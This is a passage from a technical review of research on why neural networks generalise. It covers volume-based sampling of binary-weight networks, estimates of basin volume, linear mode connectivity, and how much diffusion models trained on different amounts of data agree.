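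Gradient descent can lead a network to solutions that are worse than typical, high-volume ones, as well as to better ones. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much longer training. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare such a network to a liquid that cools too fast and freezes into a disordered glass. They found that high-volume solutions had a larger advantage here than in the earlier experiments, and they used the sampling method to build an experimental optimiser that removed the delay.

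### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggested in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that the results conflicted because the experiments used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues, by Pakman's team's description, used many. Pakman's team set out to measure what happens in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

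Every weight in their networks is either 1 or −1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings, which avoids the problem of choosing coordinates for the weights. The base network has a layer of six small image filters, a layer of 64 units and an output layer. Its 75,958 weights have $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings, a number with nearly 23,000 digits. A deeper version adds a second layer of filters, and a wider version has 128 units instead of 64.

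Pakman and colleagues wanted to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings that give training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Random draws would almost never fit the training set, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, introduced in physics in 2001. It is a random walk that becomes less likely to enter a region the more often it has been there.

The walk begins with the guess that $g=1$ for every pair of accuracies. At each step it does the following:

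1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in these experiments).
2. Calculate the new training and test accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, and otherwise return to the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current pair of accuracies by a factor $f$, which starts at $e\approx2.718$, and add one to a count of visits to that pair.

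When the walk has visited every pair about equally often, it resets the counts, replaces $f$ with its square root and continues. Each replacement makes the corrections smaller, and in these experiments the walk stopped after $\log f$ had fallen from 1 to $2^{-17}$.

Suppose one pair of accuracies has a thousand times as many networks as another. An ordinary random walk would spend a thousand times as long at the first pair. If the estimates of $g$ are correct, this walk accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the rarer pair to the more common one, which offsets the difference. Equal numbers of visits are a sign that the estimates are right, up to an overall constant. The constant doesn't affect the test accuracy at which most of the perfectly fitting networks lie.

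Even with this method, Pakman and colleagues had to take shortcuts. They tracked only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range, which they chose by trial and error to include the peak. They split that range into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk for each part on its own graphics processor, and exchanged networks between neighbouring walks. The longest run, for the wider network and 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours, or almost four weeks.

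They compared the peak with networks trained by BinaryConnect, a method that derives each binary weight from a continuous one that gradient descent can adjust. They ran BinaryConnect both with the full training set at every step and with small batches.

### Whether the advantage of training shrinks

With 30 images, full-batch gradient descent was 21 to 30 percentage points more accurate than random sampling. With 600, its lead was 5 to 14 points. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the typical solution approaches the trained one as data accumulate.

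The table gives full-batch gradient descent's lead in percentage points, and random sampling's error rate divided by gradient descent's. The ratios come from the accuracies Pakman and colleagues reported.

| Images and network | Lead, 30 images | Lead, 300 | Lead, 600 | Error ratio, 30 images | Ratio, 300 | Ratio, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
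| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.56 |

Both measures support the conclusion on Fashion-MNIST, but they disagree on MNIST. Gradient descent's lead shrinks partly because both methods make fewer errors, which leaves less room for a difference. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling's error rate had fallen from 71.5% to 25% at 600 images, and gradient descent's from 41.3% to 11.5%. The lead therefore shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. But gradient descent's relative advantage grew, because random sampling went from making 1.73 times as many errors as gradient descent to about 2.2 times as many.

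The decline isn't steady either. On MNIST, the deeper network's lead rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600, and with small batches it rose over the same interval in three of the six cases. These increases may be noise, since the accuracy of trained networks varied by several points between runs, but it's hard to tell because the figures for random sampling have no margins of error.

Even with twice as much data (600 images rather than 300), random sampling was less accurate than full-batch gradient descent. This was true for all three networks and both datasets.

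Data size also can't fully explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for volume with 40 training points, close to Peleg and Hein's 32. They also used 250 digits, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found gradient descent well ahead. The studies also differ in the number of weights per example, the width of the network and the matching of training losses. An experiment that changed one of these at a time would be more informative than another comparison of published results.

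Some of the gap may be specific to binary weights. In Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, spare units become harmless when their outgoing weights are zero, but a binary weight can't be zero, so spare units have to cancel one another out. BinaryConnect also moves through a continuous space, while the random walk does not. Pakman and colleagues say they meant to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern training, and 600 images is a far smaller dataset than those on which researchers have reported shared features in large networks.

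The peaks in test accuracy became sharper as the training set grew, so randomly chosen solutions became more similar in accuracy. This is only weak evidence of universality, because two networks that each classify 75% of images correctly can still disagree on up to half of them. Full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than the small-batch version in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the noise from small batches did not give training its advantage in these networks.

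### Several volume hypotheses

Researchers use the term "volume hypothesis" for different claims. For Pakman and colleagues, it means that good solutions fill a large volume among the weights with zero training error. They note that Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan and colleagues, use it for claims about the volume of basins with low training error. One claim can be true when the other is false, because many small basins of good solutions can together fill more space than one large basin of bad ones. A random draw would then usually be good even though the largest basin is bad.

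The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how good a typical solution has to be. Peleg and Hein's own figures support it if a typical solution only has to beat chance by a wide margin (82.8% against 50%), but refute it for that task if the solution has to match a properly trained network. Chiang and colleagues' title is justified only if the stronger version is true.

Pakman and colleagues go further and argue that volume isn't a fundamental explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the correct answers for new inputs, which neither the training set nor the architecture determines. If the correct labels for the unseen images were reversed while the training set and network stayed the same, every volume in weight space would also stay the same, but the good solutions would become the bad ones. Saying that good solutions occupy large volumes is therefore either circular or incomplete.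 They consider simplicity bias more basic. Good solutions occupy a lot of space when the right answer happens to be simple.

This argument is close to Skalse's, which is also about volume, and it seems right but incomplete. It explicitly relies on both the parameter-function map and the fact that the patterns people train networks on tend to be simple.

### Noise when data are plentiful

The experiments so far trained on the same few examples many times, whereas large language models mostly see each piece of text once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared these two situations to find out when the noise in SGD affects what a network learns. They varied the batch size, since smaller batches give noisier estimates of the gradient, and measured training in steps rather than examples so that larger batches weren't penalized for using more computation.

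They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic collection of about five million images like those in CIFAR-10, and on the photographs of ImageNet. They also trained a small version of GPT-2 on web text. When the networks reused a limited sample, such as 50,000 of the synthetic images, large batches did better at first but then got stuck, and small batches ended with a lower loss on new data. When nearly every example was new, that benefit of noise disappeared and large batches did better throughout. (For ImageNet, ten passes with randomly altered images stood in for fresh data.)

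To check whether networks trained with different amounts of noise were still heading for different solutions, Vyas and colleagues trained a network with small batches and then switched it to large ones. Its loss fell quickly, then followed the same curve as the loss of a network trained with large batches from the start, sometimes with a delay. They also compared the probabilities that networks assigned to each possible answer. After the switch, the network's probabilities differed from those of a large-batch network with the same loss about as much as two large-batch networks with different seeds differed from each other. Without the switch, the difference was larger.

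This suggests that noise has little influence on which function a network learns when data are plentiful, and more when they are limited, which fits Skalse's doubt about small datasets. The comparison doesn't show that the optimiser is unimportant with plentiful data, because every run followed gradients. Vyas and colleagues also found that weight decay can still improve results when every example is new. They measured only outputs, so their comparison would miss the effect seen in Arditi and colleagues' linear networks, where every step uses fresh examples and noise changes the hidden layer without changing the function.

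### Equal accuracy with different features

The sampling experiments are also limited mainly by their reliance on accuracy and similar measures. Peleg and Hein, Yang and colleagues, and Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy, loss or the margin between classes, but didn't compare the features the networks had learned. No published study seems to have compared the features of randomly sampled networks with those of trained ones. Even a perfect match in accuracy wouldn't show whether the two kinds of network learn similar features.

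A rough calculation gives some reason to expect a difference. If a random network fits 16 images about as often as coin tosses would, guess and check must try about 65,000 random networks, on average, to find one that fits. Choosing one network out of 65,000 takes 16 bits, and LeNet has more than 10,000 weights, so nearly every weight must be about as random as it was before the choice. That leaves very little room for filters suited to digits, even if the weights together classify most digits correctly. With 600 images in ten classes, the choice takes about 2,000 bits, still under 3% of the 75,958 bits in Pakman and colleagues' base network.

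SGD, however, can change every weight substantially while fitting the same 16 images, and it usually improved the networks that guess and check had found. If those improvements came from new features, training produced those features, not volume. If SGD mostly adjusted the later layers to make better use of random features, volume could still explain the representation, though not the accuracy.

Researchers could test this with existing methods. Guess and check produces thousands of networks that fit the same images, and researchers could use CKA and stitching to compare these networks with one another and with trained networks. The comparison would need untrained networks as a baseline, because two sampled networks could get a high similarity score without having learned any features. In a wide layer of random units, the dot product of the activations for two images is a sum over so many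 units that it is nearly the same, up to scale, for every seed.

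## Measurements of minima as the training set grows

Random sampling estimates how much weight space all solutions of a given quality occupy together. Researchers can also measure the basin of a single trained network, the region around it where the training loss stays low. They can then add or remove training examples and measure the same network again to see how the landscape around it changes with the amount of data.

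These measurements test an old idea about why networks do well on new inputs. A minimum is flat if the weights can move a long way before the loss rises much, and sharp if a small move is enough. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better. One argument is that a flat minimum needs less precise weights, so a working network can be specified with a shorter description. Another is that changing the weights moves the boundaries between classes, so if the loss stays low through many such changes, the boundaries must lie well away from the training examples.

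Curvature alone is an unreliable measure of sharpness. The network $w_2w_1x$ computes the same function, $x$, at the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). If the correct answer is $x$, the maximum curvature of the loss is about 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Measuring basin volume is partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

### How to estimate a volume

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used a method that Huang and colleagues had applied earlier. Starting from the trained weights, they choose a random direction, move along it in a straight line until the training loss reaches a threshold (usually 0.1), and record the distance $r$. After doing this for $K$ directions in a network with $n$ weights, they estimate the volume as

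$$V\approx B_n\cdot\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_i^{\,n},$$

where $B_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. They used 500 directions for most measurements.

A basin's volume scales as its radius raised to the number of weights, so a small difference in radius makes an enormous difference in volume. The paper's main network for handwritten digits has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and about 235,000 weights. If one basin's radius is 1% larger than another's in every direction, its volume is more than $10^{1000}$ times as large.

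The method has three known faults. It counts only the weights that a straight line from the centre can reach without leaving the basin, so it misses the far end of a curved valley. The largest distance also dominates the sum, so one unusually long direction can make a small basin look big. And multiplying one layer's weights by 10 while dividing the next layer's by 10 can change the measured volume without changing the function.

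Fan and colleagues reduced the rescaling problem by making each random change proportional to the size of the weights in the layer or filter it affects. They also calculated the area around a minimum of the two-weight network above, counting only the part that straight lines from the minimum can reach, and found that rescaling the weights doesn't change this area. They don't know whether this holds in higher dimensions.

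### Why the estimate is usually too small

Averaging over directions gives the right volume only if one draws more directions than is feasible. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, showed that the usual estimate is very likely too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

For example, a basin in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.316, the geometric mean of the two distances. But a random direction has a component along every axis, including the narrow ones, so it reaches the edge of the basin at about 0.14. Even the longest of 500 random directions would probably reach only about 0.15, so a volume estimate based on these directions would be more than $10^{300}$ times too small.

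The error can also reverse a comparison. A round basin of radius 0.2 has a smaller volume than this elongated one, but the method would report a larger volume for it.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the imbalance. They find those directions using the gradient sizes that the Adam optimiser already tracks for each weight during training. The corrected estimate is still right on average and is never negative, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. When two versions of the method differ by many orders of magnitude, the larger estimate is therefore almost certainly the better one. Scherlis and Belrose still don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

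They also define the region differently, requiring the network's output probabilities to stay close to those of the trained network rather than requiring low training loss. They then estimate the probability that random starting weights fall in that region, which avoids the infinite volumes that appear when some weights have no effect. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000.

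This region shrank as networks trained, which Scherlis and Belrose interpret as an increase in learned information. They also trained an image classifier to fit CIFAR-10 while doing badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network ended with a smaller region than a normally trained one, even when they measured both on test images not used in the poisoning. The poisoned network's region was larger for much of training and became smaller at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison images moved far apart.

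These results are consistent with the idea that bad solutions are rare because they occupy little space. However, they measure the size of the region where a run ends, whereas the probability of ending there depends on how many starting points lead to it. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring this in future work. They doubt that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They think it is more plausible that the probability of ending in a basin is proportional to its volume, even if training reaches some places within the basin more often than others.

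### Better solutions in smaller basins

Fan and colleagues used basin volume to study why training on a small dataset never finds the solutions that training on a large one does. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, including 1%, 10% and all of its 60,000 images, then measured the volume of every network's basin using only the small training set.

The networks trained on more data also fitted the small set, so they were solutions on its landscape too. On average, networks trained on all the images were right on 97.7% of test images, compared with 67.5% for networks trained on 60. But the more data a network had been trained on, the smaller its basin on the small set's landscape tended to be. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on the small set misses the better solutions because they occupy so little space.

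On CIFAR-10, too, the less accurate networks had larger basins. Test accuracy was 52.8% after training on the whole dataset and 19.7% after training on a thousandth of it. The pattern also held for convolutional networks, plain SGD, and two other image datasets. On all four datasets, the network trained on a given amount of data had a larger basin in the loss landscape for that amount than networks trained on more data.

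A single lucky direction can't explain the difference. On the smallest MNIST and CIFAR-10 landscapes, random steps from the small-data networks went further before reaching the threshold than any steps from the networks trained on the full dataset. But this doesn't rule out an error that depends on the basin's shape, as in the comparison between the round and elongated basins. It would be useful to repeat the measurements with Scherlis and Belrose's sampling method.

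Another possible explanation is that any network forced to fit extra examples ends up in a smaller basin. To test this, Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to training sets of 6,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding even about 3% more images, all mislabelled, noticeably shrank the basin, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs. Mislabelled images shrank it more than the same number of correctly labelled ones. Extra examples therefore do shrink the basin, but there seem to be many small basins with bad solutions and only a few with very good ones, so an optimiser that simply searched for sharp minima would probably do worse.

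When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and changed the optimiser, flatter minima tended to generalise better. Smaller batches led to larger basins and higher test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to keep the loss low at nearby weights as well as at the current ones. The relationship reverses among networks trained on different amounts of data, where flatter minima go with worse generalisation.

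At a given sample size, volume may correctly predict which kind of solution training finds, even though a much better solution exists on the same landscape. The landscape proposal could therefore explain why runs reach similar solutions even if those solutions are all poor. Fan and colleagues didn't measure whether the runs reached similar solutions, and similar accuracies don't show that they did.

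### Tasks where the trained network's basin is not the largest

The pattern failed on two smaller problems, classifying points on a spiral (the "swiss roll") and doing arithmetic modulo 97. With enough training data, a trained network sometimes had a smaller basin than networks trained on even more data. The differences were only about as large as those between seeds, and on the swiss roll the choice of loss threshold could change which basin looked larger.

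Fan and colleagues reply that the smaller basins could still have the larger total volume if there are enough of them. This is possible, but they didn't count the basins. Without a count, it's hard to see what result would refute the hypothesis, since large basins support it and small ones can always be reconciled with it by supposing there are many of them.

Networks trained on modular arithmetic also showed grokking, or delayed generalisation. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the basin steadily shrank. Zhang, Shang and colleagues, however, found that high-volume solutions generalise better in grokking. They estimated the total volume of all networks with a given loss and accuracy, whereas Fan and colleagues measured the region around one network. The two results could both be right if each good solution occupies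 a small region but there are very many of them.

On the image datasets, basin size followed a surprisingly regular rule. When Fan and colleagues measured each network on the data that had trained it, the largest distance $r_{\max}$ to the edge of the basin depended on the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha},$$

across a thousandfold range of $D$. For the main MNIST network, $\alpha$ was about −0.18. Going from 60 images to 60,000 therefore reduces the distance to about 28% of its original value, which in 235,000 dimensions divides the estimated volume by roughly $10^{129{,}000}$.

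A convolutional network, which also did better with few images, had an exponent of only −0.085. Fan and colleagues suggest that when an architecture suits the task, the small-data landscape is more like the landscape for the whole data distribution, so adding data changes it less. But the exponent also depends on the measurement method. For the main MNIST network, lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the exponent to −0.26, and not scaling the random changes to the size of the weights changed it to −0.086, almost the same as the convolutional network's.

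### The arrangement of many minima

Earlier work studied how minima are connected instead of measuring them one at a time. In chemistry, researchers map a molecule's energy landscape by finding its stable arrangements and the lowest energy barriers between them. *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (Verpoort, Lee and Wales, 2020) applied this approach to the loss landscapes of neural networks.

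Verpoort and colleagues found that with abundant data, or in a shallow network, the landscape is shaped like a single funnel, so descending from almost anywhere leads towards the same low region. With little data and a deep network, there are more minima, many with similar losses, and only low barriers separate them. Both shapes help explain why simple optimisers don't get stuck at a high loss, which was the question they set out to answer.

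The two shapes have different implications for universality. In a funnel, separate runs should tend to end in the same region. Where there are many similar minima, a run can easily reach a low loss, but the loss has little effect on which minimum it reaches. This fits Skalse's doubt about limited data, although the two cases differ in depth as well as data. Networks at different minima might still compute similar functions, which barrier heights don't measure.

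### Paths between trained networks

Two trained networks are linearly mode-connected if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. Researchers usually measure the barrier, which is the most that the loss along this line rises above the linear interpolation between the two networks' losses. A barrier of zero means the networks are connected.

Networks trained from different random starts are usually not connected in this way, but part of the reason is trivial. Suppose that one network has two hidden units and computes

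$$R(x)-R(-x)=x,\qquad R(z)=\max(0,z),$$

and that another has the same two units in the opposite order. Both output $x$. But averaging their weights gives zero everywhere, because each unit's weights are the negatives of the corresponding unit's weights in the other network, so the network halfway between them always outputs zero. If we renumber the second network's units, the two sets of weights become identical and the barrier disappears. A layer of 512 units has about $10^{1166}$ possible orders, so researchers use matching algorithms to search for a good one.

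Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reviews attempts to connect separately trained networks by renumbering their neurons. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that renumbering would be enough. Ainsworth and colleagues found that it worked for wide networks but not for standard residual networks, and Qu and Horvath later also found that the conjecture fails for standard models. Differences in numbering therefore explain some of the barriers between networks, but not all of them.

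Networks that share the beginning of their training are much easier to connect. In this experiment, researchers train one network for a while, then make copies and continue training them separately with the data in different orders. If the split comes late enough, the final networks are connected, even though they end about as far from each other as they are from the point where they split. The split can come early, often before the loss has fallen by half.

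Yunis extended this result from pairs of networks to large groups. When the networks split late enough in training, almost any weighted average of the final networks had a lower training loss than the network nearest to it, while random changes to a network's weights almost always raised its loss. The region these networks enclose has many dimensions. In one case, he trained about 300 copies and found no direction in which the region was nearly as thin as a sheet.

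The networks in one of these regions did not all compute the same function, which rules out the simplest explanation, that connected networks are copies of each other. When they didn't fit the training set perfectly, the fraction of training examples they all got right was well below the accuracy of each. This fraction was lower still for networks from several separate regions. The measure exaggerates how much the networks differ, because it falls as more networks are compared. If ten networks were each right 95% of the time and made their errors independently, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time.

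Yunis proposes that connected networks share the strongest parts of their weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each responding to one pattern in the layer's input and adding one pattern to its output. The strength of a piece is its singular value, and its two patterns are singular vectors. In networks for classifying images, generating images, recognising speech and modelling language, he found that the strongest pieces settled into their final patterns earliest. Removing the weaker half of the pieces from every matrix except the last barely affected performance.

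Two copies that split late enough to be connected also shared their strongest pieces. When Yunis added random noise to the weights before those pieces had settled, barriers between the copies and disagreement over these pieces appeared together. This suggests that averaging works because it keeps the strong pieces both networks share and weakens only those that matter less.

Networks with different starting weights were not connected by low-loss lines and did not share their strongest singular vectors, even when they saw the data in the same order after the split. Yunis concludes that these vectors depend on the starting weights as well as on the architecture and data. This favours the path reading for the weights, because every start is on the same landscape. But it doesn't show that the networks learned different features, because renumbering a hidden layer's units also changes its singular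 vectors. Yunis cites Ito and colleagues' finding that unit-matching algorithms align the strongest singular vectors of separately trained networks, so some of the apparent disagreement may come only from numbering.

A low-loss path doesn't prove that two networks share features either. Suppose that networks A and B both fit the training set perfectly but use completely different features. Build a network twice as wide, with A in one half and nothing in the other. Now gradually give the empty half B's hidden units while their output weights remain zero, which has no effect on the output. Then reduce A's output weights to zero while raising B's to their full values. Partway through, the output is

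$$(1-s)f_A(x)+s\,f_B(x),$$

where $s$ goes from 0 to 1. On every training input both functions give the correct answer, so their weighted average does too. Finally, remove A's hidden units. The training loss is zero along the whole path, but one end uses only A's features and the other only B's.

This construction needs a bend in the path and a lot of spare width, but with few training examples even a straight path can join networks that behave differently. The flat valley of the model $bx+a(x^3-x)$ is such a path. The networks along it fit the same three examples but give different outputs at $x=2$.

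## Comparisons of networks trained on different amounts of data

In the model $bx+a(x^3-x)$, adding the input 2 to the training set leaves only one function that fits, so every successful run learns it. Researchers look for a similar change in real networks by training them on increasing amounts of data and checking when they become similar.

### What different comparisons can show

The most direct test of the landscape proposal is to train networks that differ only in their random seed, so that they all share one training landscape. But when the dataset is tiny, networks can produce similar outputs simply because they have memorised the same examples. Two image generators trained on a single photograph will probably both reproduce it, whatever their inductive biases.

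Training the networks on separate samples from the same source avoids this problem, because networks that memorise will then memorise different things. The networks still share the source of the data, the training method and usually the architecture, so any agreement has to come from these. The training landscapes differ, so the landscape proposal can explain the agreement only if both landscapes lead to similar functions.

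Researchers can also train one network on a small sample and another on a larger sample that contains it, as Fan and colleagues did when they measured basins. Comparing the two networks can show whether a network with little data learns a rough version of what it would learn from more data, or something else.

Agreement between networks trained on very large datasets doesn't help much to distinguish between theories, because few functions fit that much data. Agreement also rises simply because networks become more accurate. Suppose two classifiers choose among ten classes, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. If each is right 60% of the time, they give the same answer for about 38% of images. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on about 90%.

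### Why a small dataset leads to memorised images

Diffusion models are convenient for these comparisons. Each contains a denoiser, a network that takes an image with random noise added and estimates the original. The training loss is the average squared error of this estimate. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. If these steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines the final image. Researchers can therefore give two models the same starting noise and compare the images they produce.

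Random noise could turn a training image into any other image, although most such changes are extremely unlikely. The training loss therefore depends on the denoiser's output for every possible input, not just for the training images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, give a formula for the best possible denoiser on a finite training set. In its simplest form, for training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

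$$f(y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

This is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy image $y$. For example, suppose the training set is two one-pixel images with brightness −1 and 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the denoiser turns an input of 0.5 into about 0.96, close to the training image at 1. As the noise gets weaker, the nearest training image receives almost all the weight, so a model that follows this formula ends up reproducing its training images.

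Many functions can fit a small classification training set perfectly, but only one denoising function has the lowest possible training loss, and it memorises the training data. A diffusion model that generates new images must therefore have a higher training loss, either because its architecture can't represent that function or because training didn't reach it.

When flexible diffusion models memorise the same small dataset, the data and the loss function explain why they agree. As long as training reaches the memorising solution, the amount of weight space that solution occupies doesn't matter.

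### Denoisers trained on separate photographs

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) found that pairs of denoisers went from memorising their training images to agreeing with each other as the training sets grew. They removed near-duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs, then trained the two denoisers in each pair on separate sets of between 1 and 100,000 images. The denoisers were UNets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again. They started both networks in a pair from the same noise and compared the resulting images by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists of pixel values after each is scaled to length 1.

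With 100 images or fewer, each network generated near-copies of its own training images, so the two networks in a pair produced different faces. With 1,000 images, they produced faces that resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000 images, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their training images. At this size, each network's denoising error was also about the same on new images as on its training images.

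The agreement wasn't perfect even with 100,000 images. Starting from one sample of noise, the two networks followed similar paths until about halfway through the process and then produced different faces. But the general pattern also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a different convolutional architecture with about a tenth as many weights. For bedroom pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 images per network were enough to produce nearly identical results.

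The data alone can't explain this. Without strong inductive biases, the number of images needed to learn a distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100,000 images would be far too few. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the biases to the architecture and the optimiser together, and their comparison doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't test the volume reading, because they trained every network with a gradient-based optimiser.

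Whether 100,000 images count as limited data for this network is also debatable. The UNet had 7.6 million weights, or 76 per image, so by that measure it was overparameterised. But the images were 80 by 80 pixels, so the training set contained at least 640 million pixel values, probably too many for the network to store. The networks disagreed when their datasets were small enough to memorise, and agreed when the datasets were large enough that they no longer overfit. This fits Skalse's doubt about small datasets, but it doesn't refute the landscape proposal, because networks trained on separate sets of photographs don't share a training landscape.

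### Different models trained on the same photographs

Zhang and colleagues instead compared seven diffusion models trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. The models differed in architecture, training procedure or the method of generating images. They counted two generated images as a match if a network designed to detect copied pictures gave them a similarity above 0.6, and calculated the share of matches over 10,000 starting noises. Even the least similar pair of models produced matching images for 70% of the noises.

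Agreement between the models was high with small or large training sets and lower in between. With small datasets, the models closely followed the weighted-average formula, so they agreed because they had memorised the same pictures. With large datasets, they agreed on new images. The models also differed in size, so we can't tell from the dip in the middle whether two runs with different seeds on the same loss landscape would also disagree at those dataset sizes.

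Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trained on large datasets agree because they learn the true distribution of images. To test this, they trained a diffusion model on a dataset generated by another trained model. The two models matched 80% of the time, which shows that a diffusion model can recover most of a known relationship between noise and images. But the training data came from a diffusion model, so it may have suited the second model unusually well.

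A fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that memorisation causes the agreement on small datasets. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it by training only some of its layers further on a small part of CIFAR-10. It memorised less than models trained from scratch on the same images, generated more new images, and showed less agreement.

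Architecture had little effect on ordinary image generation, which fits Hoogland's premise that many details of a network's design don't matter. It had a larger effect on inpainting, where the model fills in the missing part of a picture. UNets still agreed with other UNets, and transformers with other transformers, but agreement between the two types fell noticeably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inpainting may give the denoiser inputs unlike its training data. If so, Skalse's account predicts this result, since the architecture determines what a network does where the data constrain it little. Another possible explanation Zhang and colleagues offer is that their inpainting method also uses the network's gradients, which may differ between architectures even when the outputs are similar.

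Two older types of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed little agreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these generators don't capture the true distribution well. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan offer a different explanation in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026). These generators turn a list of random numbers into an image in one step, and rotating the list doesn't change its distribution. Two generators can therefore produce the same distribution of images but assign different images to the same list. Diffusion models don't have this ambiguity, because their loss specifies the best output for every noisy input. Their agreement thus depends partly on their training task and may not extend to other networks.

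### Predicting agreement from simple statistics

Wang and colleagues also propose a theory of when diffusion models trained on separate samples agree. They argue that much of the agreement comes from the average of the training images and their covariance, which measures how the pixels vary together. The theory describes a linear denoiser, whose output is a matrix times the noisy image plus a constant. The training images affect this denoiser only through their average and covariance, so it can't memorise individual images.

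Linear denoisers trained on separate samples can agree where flexible ones would not. For example, the one-pixel image datasets (−1, 1) and (−1.22, 0, 1.22) both have an average of 0 and a variance of about 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best linear denoiser turns an input of 0.5 into 0.4 for either dataset. The memorising formula gives 0.96 for the dataset with two images and 0.44 for the one with three.

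In practice, two samples have slightly different covariances. To predict the effect, the theory divides the variation among images into uncorrelated directions. Broad patterns, such as the outline of a face, have a large variance, and fine details have a small one. With unlimited data, the linear denoiser keeps a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)$ of the input's departure from the average in a direction with variance $\lambda_k$. With $n$ images, it behaves on average as though the noise variance were a larger number $\kappa$, which satisfies

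$$\kappa=\sigma^2+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If every direction has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, the denoiser keeps 91% of the departure from the average with unlimited data. With 1,000 images, $\kappa$ is about 2.2 and the denoiser keeps only 31%, because 1,000 images can't vary in more than 1,000 of the 3,072 directions. With 30,000 images, $\kappa$ is about 0.11 and it keeps 90%.

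Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so the theory predicts that separately trained models will agree on broad patterns first and need more data to agree on details. Once the sample size $n$ is large, the average squared disagreement between two denoisers should fall in proportion to $1/n$.

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on UNets and transformers trained on separate samples of 300 to 30,000 images. On faces of 64 by 64 pixels, UNets largely memorised samples of up to 1,000 images. With 3,000 or more, the faces a network generated were no closer to its own training images than to those in the other sample. At 3,000, the faces were also unusually smooth and close to the average face, as the theory predicts. Agreement between the two networks improved as the samples grew.

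With 30,000 images per sample, the linear model's faces looked similar to those from the deep networks. The theory also partly predicted which starting noises would produce the most disagreement. Over 1,000 noises, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual disagreement of two UNets was 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in ranks. But the actual disagreements were much larger than predicted. Shared averages and covariances therefore seem to explain why the images broadly resemble each other, but not most of the remaining differences.

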